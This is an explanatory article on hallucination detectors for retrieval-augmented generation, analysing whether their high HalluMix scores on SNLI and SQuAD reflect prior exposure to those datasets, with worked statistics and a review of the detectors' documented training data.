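# Hallucination detectors and familiar test sets: when high scores on SNLI, SQuAD and similar data reflect prior exposure

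## What hallucination detectors do and how question-answering and inference datasets became their tests

Language models sometimes make claims that their source material does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. The problem matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and a model answers a question from them. A hallucination detector takes the source text and the response and checks whether the source supports the response.

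*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a source text about the Final Fantasy video games. The text names Hironobu Sakaguchi as the creator and 1987 as the year of the first game. The response "Final Fantasy was created by Hironobu Sakaguchi" is faithful to the source. "The first game came out in 1989" would be a hallucination. So would "The first game ran on a Nintendo console", even though it's true, because the source doesn't mention consoles.

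Testing a detector takes thousands of such items with trustworthy labels, and the easiest source is data that other researchers have already labelled for other tasks. SNLI, MultiNLI and SQuAD are among the best known of these datasets. They date from 2015 to 2018 and are free to download, so a detector may have been trained on them, or its base model (the general language model it runs on or was built from) may have been. Emery and colleagues suspected this when they saw high scores on SNLI and SQuAD. If they were right, those scores are a poor guide to how well a detector will work on contracts or clinical notes.

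### Kinds of detector

The simplest kind of detector is a fine-tuned classifier. Its developers fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on labelled pairs of source and response, so that it outputs a number or a yes or no. HHEM-2.1-Open, from the company Vectara, gives a likelihood between 0 and 1 that the response is faithful to the source. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B checks one sentence against one document at a time, so anyone testing it on longer responses has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Emery and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if the model rejected any sentence in it.

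A fine-tuned judge is trained similarly but can write out its reasoning along with its verdict. Lynx, which Patronus AI built from Meta's Llama 3, receives a question, a document and an answer, and ends its output with PASS or FAIL. Its prompt, which *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) reproduces, prohibits answers that contradict the document or add anything to it. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 gives a yes or no with optional reasoning, according to *HalluGuard* (2025).

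Other developers prompt a general model instead of training one specifically to detect hallucinations. Ragas Faithfulness has a model split the response into claims and check whether the documents support each one; the score is the fraction of claims that are supported. Quotient Detections, from the company behind HalluMix, checks the response sentence by sentence. With these detectors, prior exposure to the test data can only come from the general model or from how the developers wrote the prompt.

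*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) groups hallucination detectors by the access they need: text only, word probabilities, or the model's internals. One text-only method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. Probes use the internal states of the model that writes the answer, typically by training a small classifier on them. The probe in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) is trained on RealtimeQA, a stream of questions about current events, and then tested on SQuAD and other older datasets. This keeps SQuAD's labels out of the probe's training, though the underlying model may already have been trained on SQuAD.

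### What SNLI, MultiNLI and SQuAD contain

SNLI and MultiNLI are datasets for natural language inference (NLI). Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label).

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built SNLI from photo captions. They showed crowdworkers a caption without the photo and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way, split into 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development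 (tuning and checking a system while building it) and 10,000 for the final test.

Captions describe a narrow range of situations. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI to cover more kinds of text. The dataset's 433,000 pairs draw on ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone calls. Only five appear in the training split, so the other five test how well a system handles genres it didn't train on.

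SQuAD is a reading test of 107,785 question-answer pairs. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016, *SQuAD*) had crowdworkers write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the paragraph. Because every question had an answer in the text, a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most likely. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018, *Know What You Don't Know*) therefore created SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that can't be answered from the paragraph, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text.

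### Turning the items into detection tests

NLI datasets need almost no conversion. The premise becomes the source and the hypothesis becomes the response. Entailment becomes "faithful", and neutral and contradiction both become "hallucinated". For example, SNLI pairs the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" with the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". All five annotators chose entailment, so the detection label is "faithful". Another premise describes an older and a younger man smiling, and the hypothesis has them laughing at cats on the floor. Four of five annotators chose neutral, so the label is "hallucinated" even though the cats may exist, because the premise doesn't mention them.

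Converting a SQuAD item takes more steps. One passage defines precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A single word doesn't give a detector a claim to check, so the converter combines the question and answer into a faithful response, "Gravity causes precipitation to fall." A hallucinated response needs a wrong answer. A language model could write a plausible one, giving "Wind causes precipitation to fall." The converter could also borrow the answer to another question on the same passage, such as "graupel" (a kind of soft hail), but "Graupel causes precipitation to fall" is absurd enough to reject without reading the passage. HalluMix used several of these methods on its question-answering sources, which include SQuAD 2.0. Quotient AI's *Introducing HalluMix* (2025) lists mismatched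 contexts, wrong answers written by a model and single words expanded into sentences.

The idea of turning question-answer pairs into inference examples is older than hallucination detectors. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a model, mostly on SQuAD's training split, to rewrite a question and its answer as a statement, and derived over 500,000 NLI pairs. They labeled a statement as entailed by the passage if it came from a right answer, and as not entailed if it came from a wrong answer or an unanswerable question. They used only these two labels because a wrong answer doesn't always contradict the passage.

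Rewriting a question and its answer as a sentence also introduces errors. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) reports that its conversion models often left out the answer when the question was long or complicated. The label given to the answer then no longer applies to the sentence.

How wrong answers are produced has a large effect on difficulty. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang compared the human-written unanswerable questions with ones generated by two automatic methods. The best system they tested scored at least 15 points lower on the human-written set, on a 100-point scale of overlap with the right answer. *HaluEval* (2023), a widely used detection benchmark, contains hallucinated answers written by ChatGPT and filtered to keep the difficult ones.

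Two papers that report results "on SQuAD" may have run different tests. *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (2025) takes just over 100 unanswerable questions, cuts each passage to 300 characters and counts the items as hallucinations. Li and colleagues have language models generate new answers to SQuAD 2.0 questions, and GPT-4o-mini labels each one by comparing it with the reference answers. The use of HaluEval also varies. Its items come with a correct answer and a hallucinated one, but *CHORD* (2026) has a model write its own answer and reserves the supplied hallucination for the evaluation. A detector that had memorised HaluEval's original wrong answers would gain less from them in that set-up.

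### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

A detector might give each of ten responses, eight faithful and two hallucinated, a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The hallucinated ones get 0.9 and 0.4. One faithful response gets 0.7, and the other seven get 0.3 or less. If the detector flags everything above 0.5, it catches one hallucination, misses the other and raises one false alarm.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. A detector that called every item faithful would also score 80%. Balanced accuracy calculates the share of right verdicts separately for hallucinated and faithful items and averages the two, which gives (1/2 + 7/8) / 2, or about 69%. The detector that calls everything faithful gets 50%. Accuracy can mislead in the same way on SNLI. With neutral and contradiction merged, always choosing the larger class scores 66%, as Bowman and colleagues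 calculated.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random hallucinated item gets a higher suspicion score than a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs, and only one is in the wrong order (the hallucinated item scores 0.4 and the faithful one 0.7), so the AUROC is 15/16, about 0.94. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch both hallucinations and raise accuracy to 90% without changing the AUROC.

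### How earlier contact can raise a score

Text exposure means that a test set's passages were in the training data, without the labels. For SQuAD this is very likely with any large model, since the passages come from Wikipedia, and Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) point out in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that developers commonly train on Wikipedia. A detector might then accept the sentence about gravity because its base model learned the fact in training, without using the passage. The score would partly measure general knowledge, which helps little with a company's internal documents. SNLI should offer less of this advantage, because training on a caption doesn't teach a model whether a new sentence follows from it.

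Label exposure is more direct. It occurs when the detector's training data included labelled test items or labelled items from the same dataset's training split. Converting the dataset into a hallucination test gives little protection, because changing the soccer pair's label from "entailment" to "faithful" leaves its text unchanged. A detector trained on the test items may be recalling answers, so its score could be almost useless for predicting how it performs on new text. If it saw only the training split, it has practised on the same kind of item, and its score is a valid measure of skill at that kind.

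Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. Sainz and colleagues count exposure to a training split's labels as mild contamination. In their view, it leaves comparisons between models trained on the same split intact but rules out any claim that a model does the task without having seen examples. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, do not count it, and they generally exclude test passages without labels too. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a narrow definition that is easier to work with, in which contamination means that test items were in the training data. Under this definition, training on a public training split is legitimate, and is what the split is for, as long as nobody presents the result as performance on an unfamiliar task.

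Palavalli and colleagues also tried to measure the difference by giving copies of GPT-2 Large extra training on either SQuAD test items or similar items from outside the test, then fine-tuning all of them on a separate training portion. Most copies from both groups beat a model that had only the fine-tuning. Test items tended to help more than similar ones, even when GPT-3.5 had rewritten the answers, which simple text matching can miss. Turning the items into multiple-choice questions reduced the benefit but didn't remove it, so a model can still gain from having seen test items in another format. The sizes of these effects won't carry over to detectors, because GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards and the task was answering questions.

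Developers also cannot easily keep test items out of training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread through code repositories, forums and derivative datasets. Benchmarks converted into hallucination tests are derivative datasets too.

Construction exposure means that the detector trained on hallucinations made by the same procedure as those in the test. It can occur even when the training and test data share no passages or labels. In *Osiris*, Shan, Bauer and Manning (2025) altered question-answering items to contain hallucinations, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on a separate benchmark, RAGTruth. Had they tested it on more of their own altered items, the model could have scored well by recognising the alterations. Likewise, a detector trained on errors written by ChatGPT may learn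 how ChatGPT writes errors, and would then do well on HaluEval without being very good at catching the mistakes that models make unprompted.

Finally, a developer can tune a detector to a public test set without changing its training data. They might try twenty prompts on it and keep the best, or lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 because accuracy goes up. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists this repeated querying of one held-out set among the ways test information reaches a model. Some of the gain is luck with those particular items and would disappear on new ones. The SQuAD 2.0 team avoided the problem by choosing thresholds on the development split, and Emery and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.5.

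A detector can also score high on a familiar dataset and low elsewhere without any leak, because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained or tested on and the data it meets later. Williams and colleagues trained the same 2017-era inference model separately on SNLI and MultiNLI. On the SNLI test, it scored 86.7% after training on SNLI and 60.7% after training on MultiNLI, a 26-point gap without any leak. Yet the model trained on MultiNLI did about equally well on MultiNLI's familiar and unfamiliar genres (72.3% and 72.1%), so a change of topic or style need not lower scores much when the data is collected the same way.

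Distribution shift can distort the results of even tools built to detect prior exposure. *WildTrace* (2026) examined a score meant to separate texts a model had trained on from texts it had not. The score separated mathematics items from question-answering items with an AUROC of 0.95, although the model had trained on neither.

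## Score differences between the parts of one benchmark

The suspicion that high scores on SNLI and SQuAD reflect prior exposure came from a table of results. Emery and colleagues ran seven detectors on HalluMix, which combines items from 18 existing datasets, and reported each detector's accuracy on each dataset. Several detectors did very well on some datasets and barely better than guessing on others. Prior exposure could explain these differences, but so could several other factors.

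### How HalluMix works

HalluMix has about 6,500 items, roughly half faithful and half hallucinated, drawn from 18 datasets. Six are NLI datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, the smaller RTE and WNLI, plus a harder subset of SNLI and a collection that merges SNLI with MultiNLI. Five are question-answering datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, DROP (whose questions often need counting or arithmetic), PubMedQA (based on biomedical research papers) and NarrativeQA (about stories). The other seven are mostly summarisation datasets, covering news, dialogue, scientific papers and government reports.

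The hallucinations differ from source to source. For summaries, Emery and colleagues paired each hallucinated summary with an unrelated document. For DROP, they replaced the right answer with another of the same type from the same passage. For example, one number might replace another.

They then cut every source text into chunks of whole sentences and shuffled the chunks. They added ten random chunks from other documents to the faithful items only, to imitate a retrieval system that fetches irrelevant material. A detector judging the Final Fantasy response therefore also receives sentences about a family's dead pet pig, a thrash metal album and ancient Egypt.

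Five of the detectors are Lynx, HHEM-2.1-Open, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, Ragas Faithfulness and Quotient Detections. The other two, Azure Groundedness from Microsoft and Vertex AI Grounding from Google, are closed commercial services. Quotient Detections had the highest accuracy (0.821), followed by Bespoke-MiniCheck and Lynx (both 0.808), Ragas (0.787), Azure (0.784), HHEM (0.749) and Vertex (0.727). Azure's figure is probably too high, because the team couldn't get results from it on 304 of the longest items.

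Most of the errors were false alarms. Quotient Detections caught 93% of the hallucinations, but only 76% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. With equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses, it must have flagged about 29% of the faithful ones. For Vertex, the same calculation gives about 45%.

### The inference from SNLI and SQuAD

Emery and colleagues give SNLI and SQuAD as examples of famous datasets where a high score "could indicate exposure during pretraining or fine-tuning". They add that exposure may not invalidate the performance, though it raises questions about how well a detector generalises. They don't say which detectors they suspect, and they didn't check any training data. Quotient AI's blog post is less careful, listing "sub-source overfitting" as a key finding and taking it as a sign of limited generalisability.

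The table below gives accuracy on five of the sources. GovReport consists of government reports and their summaries.

| Detector | SNLI | SQuAD 2.0 | DROP | PubMedQA | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.806 | 0.624 | 0.597 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.766 | 0.572 | 0.509 |
| Lynx 8B | 0.699 | 0.890 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.943 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 0.858 | 0.892 | 0.736 | 0.586 | 0.703 |
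| Azure Groundedness | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.708 | 0.596 | 0.500 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.833 | 0.818 | 0.478 | 0.670 | 0.915 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 0.749 | 0.890 | 0.586 | 0.542 | 0.882 |

Six of the seven detectors score 15 to 35 points higher on SQuAD than on PubMedQA. The exception is Lynx, whose training mix included both PubMedQA and DROP.

Emery and colleagues give no error bars, so the first step is to check whether gaps like these could be due to chance. The standard error of an accuracy score *p* on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets half of 164 problems right, whose score has a standard error of 4 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

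The number of items per source isn't stated, but it can be estimated from the scores, because each score must be a whole number of right answers divided by the total. The scores fit 500 items for each question-answering source, 366 for SNLI, and around 200 for each summarisation source. At those sizes, the margin of error is 3.3 points either way for Quotient's SNLI score and 4.2 for its PubMedQA score. The gap between its SQuAD and PubMedQA scores is 29.6 points, with a margin of error of 4.9, so it is too large to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the order of the top four detectors on SNLI, which are within 3 points of each other. Scores on two summarisation sources may need to differ by as much as 9 or 10 points before the difference means much.

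The big gaps are real, but PubMedQA may simply be harder than SQuAD, so a big gap between them isn't yet a sign of exposure. A rough way to allow for difficulty is to predict each score by adding the detector's average over all 18 sources to the source's average over all seven detectors, then subtracting the average of the whole table. Bespoke-MiniCheck averages 0.787, SNLI averages 0.825, and the whole table averages 0.779, so the prediction for Bespoke-MiniCheck on SNLI is 0.787 + 0.825 − 0.779 = 0.833. Its actual score is 0.880, just under 5 points higher.

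That is the largest surplus any detector has on SNLI, though Azure's is almost the same. The largest on SQuAD is Vertex's, at about 4 points. Elsewhere in the table, some surpluses reach 20 points or more, including Bespoke-MiniCheck's on WNLI and HHEM's on summaries of arXiv papers. The largest is Lynx's on PubMedQA, at 25 points. If exposure had helped particular detectors a lot on SNLI or SQuAD, they should have unusually large surpluses there, but none do. The only detector that stands out on SNLI is Lynx, which scores 15 points below its prediction.

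SQuAD is unusual because all the detectors do well on it. Its average score of 0.891 is the highest of the 18 sources (SNLI is eighth). Prior exposure could be the reason if it reached all seven detectors, most plausibly through base models that had learned from SQuAD or from the Wikipedia articles behind it. But the scores would be the same if SQuAD were just an easy dataset.

A well-known test set doesn't guarantee a high score either. WNLI is part of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests that also includes RTE and MultiNLI, so a developer who downloaded one could easily have had all three. Yet HHEM and Vertex scored only 0.488 and 0.502 on WNLI, about the same as guessing. A score in the high 80s on SNLI also isn't very unusual for a general model. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on SNLI without fine-tuning, and it got 87.9% right. RoBERTa-large, an older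 and smaller model, reached 93.1% after fine-tuning. SNLI may have been in GPT-4o-mini's general training data, but the model got its score without being built around the dataset.

### SNLI against SNLI-hard

HalluMix contains a second set of SNLI items, called SNLI-hard. Comparing detectors' scores on the two sets could reveal overfitting, but that depends on how the hard items were chosen.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to guess SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. It labelled 67% of the test set correctly. They called those items easy and the rest hard. The dataset's page, Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, also describes the hard items as a subset of the test set. A hard item is therefore one where wording habits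 in the hypothesis pointed to the wrong label or gave too little indication of the right one, and it may not require difficult reasoning.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained three of the best inference models of the time on SNLI's training split. The models scored between 84.7% and 86.5% on the full test set and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the hard part, a drop of 14 to 15 points. The models had evidently relied a good deal on the wording habits.

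The HalluMix detectors show nothing like this. The margins below are 95% margins on the change, assuming 366 SNLI items and 369 hard ones.

| Detector | SNLI | SNLI-hard | Change (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 0.885 | 0.856 | −2.9 | ±4.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.880 | 0.921 | +4.1 | ±4.3 |
| Lynx 8B | 0.699 | 0.686 | −1.3 | ±6.7 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 0.858 | 0.813 | −4.5 | ±5.3 |
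| Azure Groundedness | 0.869 | 0.878 | +0.9 | ±4.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.833 | 0.789 | −4.4 | ±5.7 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 0.749 | 0.694 | −5.5 | ±6.5 |

None of the changes is larger than its margin of error. The samples are large enough to rule out a 14-point drop in any detector, but not a drop of about 5 points.

Part of the difference from 2018 may come from the conversion. The hypothesis-only classifier chose among three labels, and HalluMix merges two of them, neutral and contradiction. If the classifier labeled a neutral hypothesis a contradiction, the item counts as hard, but a detector that made the same mistake would be scored as correct in HalluMix. The hard set is therefore less hard here than it was for Gururangan and colleagues.

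We could learn little about exposure from even a perfectly clean comparison. The hard items come from the same public files as the easy ones, so a detector that had memorised the SNLI test set would score about equally on both, as would a detector that was good at inference. SNLI-hard can reveal reliance on wording habits, but at these sample sizes it reveals no large reliance in any of the seven detectors.

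### Other explanations for the gaps

Emery and colleagues discuss response length more than any other explanation. The average response is 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the NLI items, 32 in the question-answering items and 174 in the summaries. Quotient Detections and Bespoke-MiniCheck, which check one sentence at a time, do well on the short items and poorly on long summaries. Lynx and HHEM, which read the whole response against one continuous text, tend to do the reverse.

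Some of the difference comes from response length, because a sentence-by-sentence detector rejects the whole response if it rejects any sentence. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, and these errors are independent, a faithful one-sentence response passes 95% of the time, but a faithful twenty-sentence response passes only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Emery and colleagues found that both sentence-based detectors caught nearly all of the hallucinated summaries. If Bespoke-MiniCheck caught every one in GovReport, its accuracy of 0.509 means it accepted only about 2% of the faithful ones. On the same assumption, Quotient's accuracy of 0.597 means it accepted about 19%. Emery and colleagues suggest that cutting a text into sentences also removes context, such as whom "she" refers to, which would increase the share of supported sentences wrongly rejected.

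The strict rule is deliberate. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) applies the same rule to claims, so that several faithful claims can't outweigh an unfaithful one. But the rule also means that a detector can score very well on SNLI and very poorly on government reports without prior exposure to either.

*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) tests a detector that relies on how confident the answering model was in each word and doesn't use a source text. It compares two versions on the same responses, one based on the least confident short span and the other on the least confident sentence. Moving from spans to sentences lowered the AUROC on SQuAD from 0.78 to 0.60 on one of the paper's two measures, and from 0.77 to 0.63 on the other. On RAGTruth, where responses are longer, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.67. Neither version involves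 training a detector, so a difference in exposure can't be the cause of these changes.

Answer length can also matter within a single dataset. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged how faithful answers were to their sources, with 50 answers for each style of prompt. Longer answers got lower scores, and the correlation was strongest on SQuAD 2.0, at −0.56. On two datasets whose questions require combining several facts, it was about −0.25, weak enough to be due to chance. Longer answers may contain more unsupported claims, so the judge wasn't necessarily wrong. HalluMix's SQuAD responses are short sentences, and a benchmark with long answers to the same questions could well produce different scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that response length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do, because wrong answers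 tend to be longer. Length can't explain detectors' success on HalluMix's mismatched summaries, because these are ordinary human summaries attached to the wrong documents.

The detectors also need different inputs. Lynx and HHEM accept only one source text, so Emery and colleagues joined the shuffled chunks for them and gave the other detectors a list. Lynx and Ragas also expect a question. NLI items and summaries don't have one, so the team entered "None". This may have hurt Lynx on SNLI, since its developers built it around questions. But it can't be the only cause, because Lynx also got "None" with the GovReport summaries and scored 0.943. Its two lowest summarisation scores, 0.725 and 0.730, are on XSum, which has very short news summaries, and on a source made of single sentences. Short responses therefore look like a bigger problem for Lynx than missing questions.

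The hallucinations also vary in how hard they are to detect. One item in the paper's appendix pairs a report of a Bengals–Broncos football game with the response "The first field goal was by the Ravens." The passage mentions the Ravens, but only as the winners of another game the day before, so rejecting the response depends on identifying who kicked the first field goal. It is much easier to reject a summary of a physics paper attached to an article about hospitals. This difference alone could make a detector do worse on DROP than on NarrativeQA, where the wrong answers come from unrelated stories.

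A detector's score can depend on how a benchmark's hallucinations were made. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors and measured F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are right. The detectors scored 99.6% on HaluEval, whose hallucinations ChatGPT wrote on request, but 66% to 69% on RAGTruth and the team's own TRIVIA+, which contain mistakes that models made unprompted. Hallucinations are also rarer in those two benchmarks, which tends to lower F1 but is unlikely to lower it by 30 points.

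Datasets differ in difficulty even when exposure is about the same. Li and colleagues divided each of their 17 datasets into training, validation and test portions in the same proportions. SAPLMA, a probe, was trained on labelled examples of both tool use and summarisation, but it had an AUROC of 0.93 on tool use with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 on summarisation.

Like exposure, each of these explanations predicts that a particular detector will do unusually well or badly on a particular source. Averages can correct for a source that is hard for every detector, but not for one that is hard only for detectors that work sentence by sentence, or only for those that expect a question. HalluMix's sources also differ in length, format, topic and type of hallucination, as well as in how likely a developer is to have trained on them. A table of finished scores therefore can't isolate the effect of exposure.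 To do that, researchers would need to test detectors on unpublished items made the same way as SNLI's or SQuAD's, or test the same model before and after it trained on the dataset.

### Weaknesses of the benchmark

Emery and colleagues added irrelevant chunks only to faithful items, to avoid accidentally supplying evidence for a hallucinated claim. That is a sensible worry, though ten random chunks would rarely supply such evidence. The choice causes two problems. The first is that it makes only the faithful items harder. A detector confused by irrelevant text will raise false alarms on these items, and most of the detectors' errors were false alarms. If both kinds of item had the same irrelevant chunks, some of those errors might disappear or be replaced by missed hallucinations.

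The second problem is that the unrelated text reveals the label. In SNLI, a hallucinated item has a single caption as its source, while a faithful item has a caption plus ten unrelated chunks. A program could label nearly every SNLI item correctly by counting the chunks, without reading any of them. Detectors built before HalluMix came out could not have learned this shortcut, but a detector trained on HalluMix now could score very high without being able to detect hallucinations.

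The clutter also makes it harder to judge whether a model has seen the items before. Emery and colleagues warn that each item has changed too much to count as equivalent to the original. That is fair for the faithful items, but a hallucinated SNLI item is just the original caption and hypothesis with a new label, so a model that remembered the pair could still recognise it.

A randomly mismatched summary is about a completely different subject from the document, whereas a real summarising model is more likely to get a date wrong or overstate a finding. HHEM's 0.926 on arXiv papers is therefore good evidence that it accepts faithful summaries of long texts, but poor evidence that it would catch a wrong date. The team also labelled human-written summaries as faithful by default, so if a summary's author added a detail from outside the document, a detector that correctly flagged it would be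 marked wrong.

Finally, Quotient AI built the benchmark and also sells Quotient Detections, the detector that scored highest. The paper openly reports where Quotient Detections does badly, and nothing in it suggests manipulation. But the firm chose the sources and the rules, and it could test its own detector on the items before any competitor had seen them. The lead is also fragile, at 1.3 points over Bespoke-MiniCheck and Lynx, which is about the size of the 95% margin if each detector had been tested on its own sample of 6,500 items. Because all the detectors were tested on the same items, an item-by-item comparison would be more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing such paired differences, but Emery and colleagues didn't publish them.

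The ranking also depends on how much each source counts. Judging by the scores, the summarisation sources seem to have contributed fewer items than the others, which favours detectors that struggle with summaries. If all 18 sources are weighted equally, Lynx comes first with 0.807, ahead of Quotient Detections with 0.801. That gap is too small to show that Lynx is better, but the change in ranking weakens the claim that Quotient's detector is the best of the seven. Emery and colleagues also report that Lynx falls from third place to fifth when the summaries are excluded.

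Later researchers have given HalluMix little attention. Li and colleagues say that it mainly tests commercial-style tools and leaves out academic methods such as probes. They also mark it as not covering reading comprehension, although it includes SQuAD 2.0. Chen and colleagues compare 23 earlier detection benchmarks but don't list HalluMix. It would fail their first requirement, that the hallucinations be mistakes language models made naturally.

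## What the developers' training records show

A detector's developers may have documented its training data, which could show whether it was previously exposed to SNLI or SQuAD. HalluMix's scores can't show this. Many developers name their training datasets in a model card, a web page that describes a downloadable model. Others describe the data in a paper or leave clues in their sample code.

The table below shows whether detectors were exposed to labelled data from four of HalluMix's sources. "Via base" means the base model was trained on the labelled data. "No" means the developers described their own fine-tuning data and it doesn't include the dataset, though the base model may still have been trained on it. "Not listed" means the available descriptions name some datasets but not this one, and may be incomplete.

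| Detector | Base model | SNLI | SQuAD | DROP | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | DeBERTa-v3, already trained on NLI | Via base | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | FLAN-T5 | Via base | Via base | Via base | Via base |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | InternLM2.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Lynx 8B | Llama 3.1 | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| AlignScore | RoBERTa | Likely | Possible | Unclear | Unclear |
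| Mixture-of-experts probe (2026) | Several | No | No | No | No |

### HHEM-1.0

Vectara released the first version of HHEM, HHEM-1.0, in late 2023. Its model card describes two stages of training, first on NLI data and then on datasets labelled for factual consistency, "including FEVER, Vitamin C and PAWS". The card doesn't name the NLI datasets, but the training code starts from the public model nli-deberta-v3-base. Hugging Face's card for that model, *Cross-Encoder for Natural Language Inference*, lists SNLI and MultiNLI as the training data and reports 92.4% accuracy on SNLI's test set. The records therefore show that HHEM-1.0 was exposed to SNLI labels through its base model.

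The card also has seven sentence pairs for users to try, and five of them take their premise from SNLI's training split. One premise, "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane", is the first in the training file, according to a course notebook by Potts. Vectara copied two of the five pairs exactly and reworded the hypothesis in the other three, based on a comparison with the copy of the split on Hugging Face. In one SNLI pair, a boy jumps on a skateboard in the middle of a red bridge, and the false hypothesis is "The boy skates down the sidewalk." Vectara added "on a blue bridge" to the hypothesis.

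HHEM-1.0 got all five right, scoring each above 0.99 or below 0.002. It gave only 0.61 to a pair that doesn't come from those SNLI premises, in which "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" is supposed to follow from "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink". Seven pairs are too few to prove much, and buying a drink isn't quite the same as drinking it. But anyone who tried the model on these examples was mostly testing it on sentences that its base model had been trained on.

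HHEM-1.0 did far worse on answers written by language models. On the card for the newer version, Vectara reports a balanced accuracy of 52.6% on RAGTruth's question-answering items and 53.4% on its summaries, barely better than guessing. Length may explain some of this, since HHEM-1.0 can read only 512 tokens at a time and source texts in RAG are often longer. On AggreFact, which consists of summaries by older models, HHEM-1.0 scored 78.9%.

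### HHEM-2.1-Open

Vectara has published less about the version in HalluMix. The card lists the base model as T5-base, Google's language model, but the sample code loads the tokenizer of FLAN-T5, a later variant. Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a converted copy of the detector, identifies the base as FLAN-T5. Neither the card nor Vectara's announcement, *HHEM 2.1*, names any fine-tuning data, although both name the test sets. The only documented exposure therefore comes from FLAN-T5.

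Google made FLAN-T5 by instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many existing datasets rewritten as instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes the first collection, which drew on 62 datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI, WNLI, DROP and both versions of SQuAD. The team wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset and used at most 30,000 of its training examples. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes how this collection became part of a much larger one with 1,836 tasks, which Google used to train FLAN-T5. FLAN-T5 therefore very probably trained on labelled items from all four datasets in the table. The dataset tags on Google's *flan-t5-base* (2022) also include e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, which is a more direct sign that the model trained on SNLI.

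On HalluMix, HHEM-2.1-Open's accuracy was 0.833 for examples from SNLI, 0.818 for SQuAD 2.0, 0.478 for DROP and 0.488 for WNLI. The DROP and WNLI scores are no better than guessing, so exposure to those datasets was not enough for a high score.

HHEM's poor result on DROP may be partly due to a change in the task. FLAN-T5 was trained to answer DROP's questions, whereas HalluMix removes the question and has the detector judge whether a statement is supported. But SQuAD was changed in a similar way, and HHEM still scored 0.818 on it. The swapped answers in HalluMix probably matter more, because detecting them requires working out what each number in the passage refers to. HHEM also did poorly on DROP in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, where Ashish Sardana found only two detectors useful on that dataset, neither of them HHEM.

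The failure on WNLI is more surprising because its format hardly changed. Most of HalluMix's WNLI items probably come from the training split, too, since the public release has labels for only 71 pairs outside that split and the seven detectors' scores are consistent with 500 items. FLAN-T5 may therefore have trained on most of these pairs with their labels, yet a detector built on it still failed to separate the supported ones from the rest. Bespoke-MiniCheck, which had no WNLI data in its fine-tuning, scored 0.902. It has about 70 times as many parameters as HHEM, and its size seems to have mattered more than exposure did.

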